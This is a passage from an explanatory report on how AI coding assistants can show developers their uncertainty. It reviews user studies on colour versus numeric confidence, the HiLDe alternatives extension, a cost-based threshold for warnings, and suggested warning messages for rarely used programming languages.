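In interviews after the experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues showed participants a design with one score for the whole completion. Most disliked it because it wouldn't help them find the error. But they also worried about highlighting too many tokens, which one participant called "a sea of color". Some suggested marking lines or blocks that do one particular job.

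Klassert recommends that a tool combine the two levels by first estimating whether the answer as a whole is wrong and only then ranking its lines. In programs already known to be wrong, the three highest-ranked lines included the point of failure 81% of the time in the best setting. Picking out faulty lines from a mixture of right and wrong programs was much harder.

Starting with the whole answer also reveals doubts that are small on each line but add up. If each line of a 20-line program has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, but a tool that marks only lines with at least a 10% chance of error would mark none of them.

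### Colour or numbers

Almost all participants in the same interviews rejected exact percentages, because they didn't know what to do with them and had no time to work it out. Some liked darker and lighter shades, which would show them where to look first in a long piece of code.

Koohestani and colleagues studied how to show developers at JetBrains that code is uncertain. Three professional designers sketched possible displays in 90-minute sessions and advised showing little by default, with details on request. In later interviews, five developers preferred seeing marks on several lines at once, and they preferred reasons to numbers. All five wanted to set the uncertainty threshold themselves.

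The researchers made two pictures of an editor based on these preferences and showed them to 153 professional developers. In one, a yellow signal accompanied an automatic completion and displayed a message when the developer pointed at it. In the other, yellow highlighting marked lines of medium reliability in a longer piece of generated code. Both designs had median ratings of 3 out of 5 for usefulness, 3 for effect on trust and 2 for disruption. When asked to choose, 76 developers (51.4%) preferred the highlighted lines, 55 (37.2%) preferred the completion signal, and 17 (11.5%) wanted neither.

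Koohestani and colleagues conclude that developers prefer colour to numbers, but both designs in the survey used colour, and the designers had included numbers among their suggestions. The evidence against numbers therefore comes only from the five interviews, although it agrees with what participants told Vasconcelos and colleagues.

The survey participants also looked at still pictures and didn't review any code, so their preferences don't show whether the yellow lines would have helped them catch an error. The lukewarm median of 3 is consistent with the other JetBrains survey, in which 87.5% of developers wanted to see confidence scores, because that figure includes everyone who answered "moderately useful".

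### Alternatives and reasons

*HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes an editor extension that marks consequential choices in generated code. At each uncertain token, a second model classifies the alternatives as changing what the program does, changing only its style or producing invalid code. The extension plays down stylistic choices, which usually leaves only a few marks per completion. When the developer selects a mark, the extension lists the alternatives with a short explanation of each. For a line that hashed a password with SHA-256, the list included the stronger method scrypt and `hashlib.hash`, which the second model labelled as an invalid function.

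The researchers tested the extension with 18 people, mostly students, on security-related tasks in Python and C. Each person did two tasks with the extension and two with an ordinary assistant based on the same model. Their code had an average of 2.7 vulnerabilities with the extension and 3.9 without it, or 31% fewer. They also looked at each completion for longer before accepting it, an average of 76 seconds with the extension and 36 without it.

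The ordinary assistant could show up to five complete versions of the code. Five participants saw the same pattern in several versions and assumed it was the standard or correct way to do the job. This assumption would be especially risky in a rare language, where a model may repeat the same invented function in every version.

The participants in the earlier interviews had seen little use for alternative tokens because they could easily retype a token themselves, which makes sense for a missing colon. In the *HiLDe* tasks, the alternatives involved security, which most participants knew little about, and came with explanations. But the explanations depend on the information available to the second model. It could reject `hashlib.hash` because `hashlib` is a well-known part of Python, but it would need the documentation to reject `upload_file` in nimbusdrop.

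Explanations don't always make people more careful. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports that the level of explanation had different effects on developers' trust in the AI and on how often they agreed with it. It suggests that more explanation may lead developers to question the AI more often. But Koohestani and colleagues cite research in which explanations often increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. An explanation is probably most useful when the developer can check it.

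### When to warn

A warning is worthwhile if the check it prompts costs less than the errors it prevents. Suppose a check takes *c* minutes, a missed error costs *L* minutes, and the code has a probability *p* of being wrong. Accepting the code unchecked has an expected cost of *pL*, so checking pays when

p > c ÷ L.

If a check takes 5 minutes and a missed error wastes 60, the developer should check whenever the chance of error exceeds 1 in 12, or about 8.3%. The tool should warn about any answer with a calibrated confidence below about 0.92.

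Suppose an answer in a rare language has a score of 0.95, but answers with that score are right only 68% of the time.

| | If the score were accurate | In the rare language |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 5% | 32% |
| Expected cost without a check | 3 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Cost of a check | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

The tool shows no warning because 5% is below the threshold. The developer accepts the code and loses 19 minutes on average, when a 5-minute check would have been enough.

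This calculation assumes that checking finds every error. If it finds only a share *d* of them, the threshold rises to c ÷ (dL). For a developer who finds half the errors, the threshold is 1 in 6, so checking the rare-language answer is still worthwhile. For one who finds only a quarter, it is 1 in 3, slightly more than the 32% chance of error, so checking is no longer worthwhile. A newcomer to the language may be in this position. The warning should then suggest a more effective check, such as running the code or opening a particular page of documentation.

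Given these times, calibration matters more than discrimination. If the tool is calibrated to the 32% error rate of the rare-language answers, it can prompt the developer to check all of them, which lowers the average time lost from 19 minutes to 5. Suppose a better score could also divide the answers into two equal groups, one right 95% of the time and the other 41%. The developer would check only the second group, and the average time lost would fall from 5 minutes to 4.

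*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* suggests showing the code first and the confidence shortly afterwards, which would leave time for slower methods of estimating it. But participants in the 2023 interviews disliked marks that updated automatically as they edited, and some wanted a button to recalculate them. A warning about an invented package is more urgent and should appear before the developer or an agent installs anything.

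### Warnings for rare languages

In a rare language, a tool may have little basis for a precise confidence percentage but still be able to report a specific fact. The messages below are suggestions, and their version numbers are fictional.

| Evidence | Message |
|---|---|
| A search of the library's documentation doesn't find the function | "`upload_file` was not found in the nimbusdrop 1.2 documentation." |
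| The function's arguments changed between versions | "This call matches version 2.0, but your project uses 1.8." |
| Testers have checked too few answers in the language | "There is little evidence about how reliable this assistant is in Julia." |
| Many tested answers in the language were wrong | "About one in three tested answers in this language was wrong. Run this code before using it." |

When the tool can't find a function, "not found in the documentation" is more accurate than "does not exist", because documentation can be incomplete or out of date. The message should include the version and a link to the page, so that the developer can check it in a few seconds. If the library has no complete list of functions, a failed search is weak evidence that a function doesn't exist, and the tool shouldn't present it as a sign of an error.

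The tool should keep the message about the lack of tests for Julia separate from the message that one in three answers is wrong. That lack doesn't mean the assistant is bad at Julia, and a developer who assumes it does may reject good code. Both messages apply to the whole language, so the tool can show them once when a project starts and keep them in a corner of the editor. Repeating them on every line would distract the developer without helping them find the error. Marks within the code should be for specific findings, such as the missing function.

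None of these user studies tested a display in a rare language. The proposed experiment with R and JavaScript programmers could test one by giving half the participants these messages. The researchers would again need to measure underreliance as well as overreliance, in case the messages only made people suspicious of all R code.
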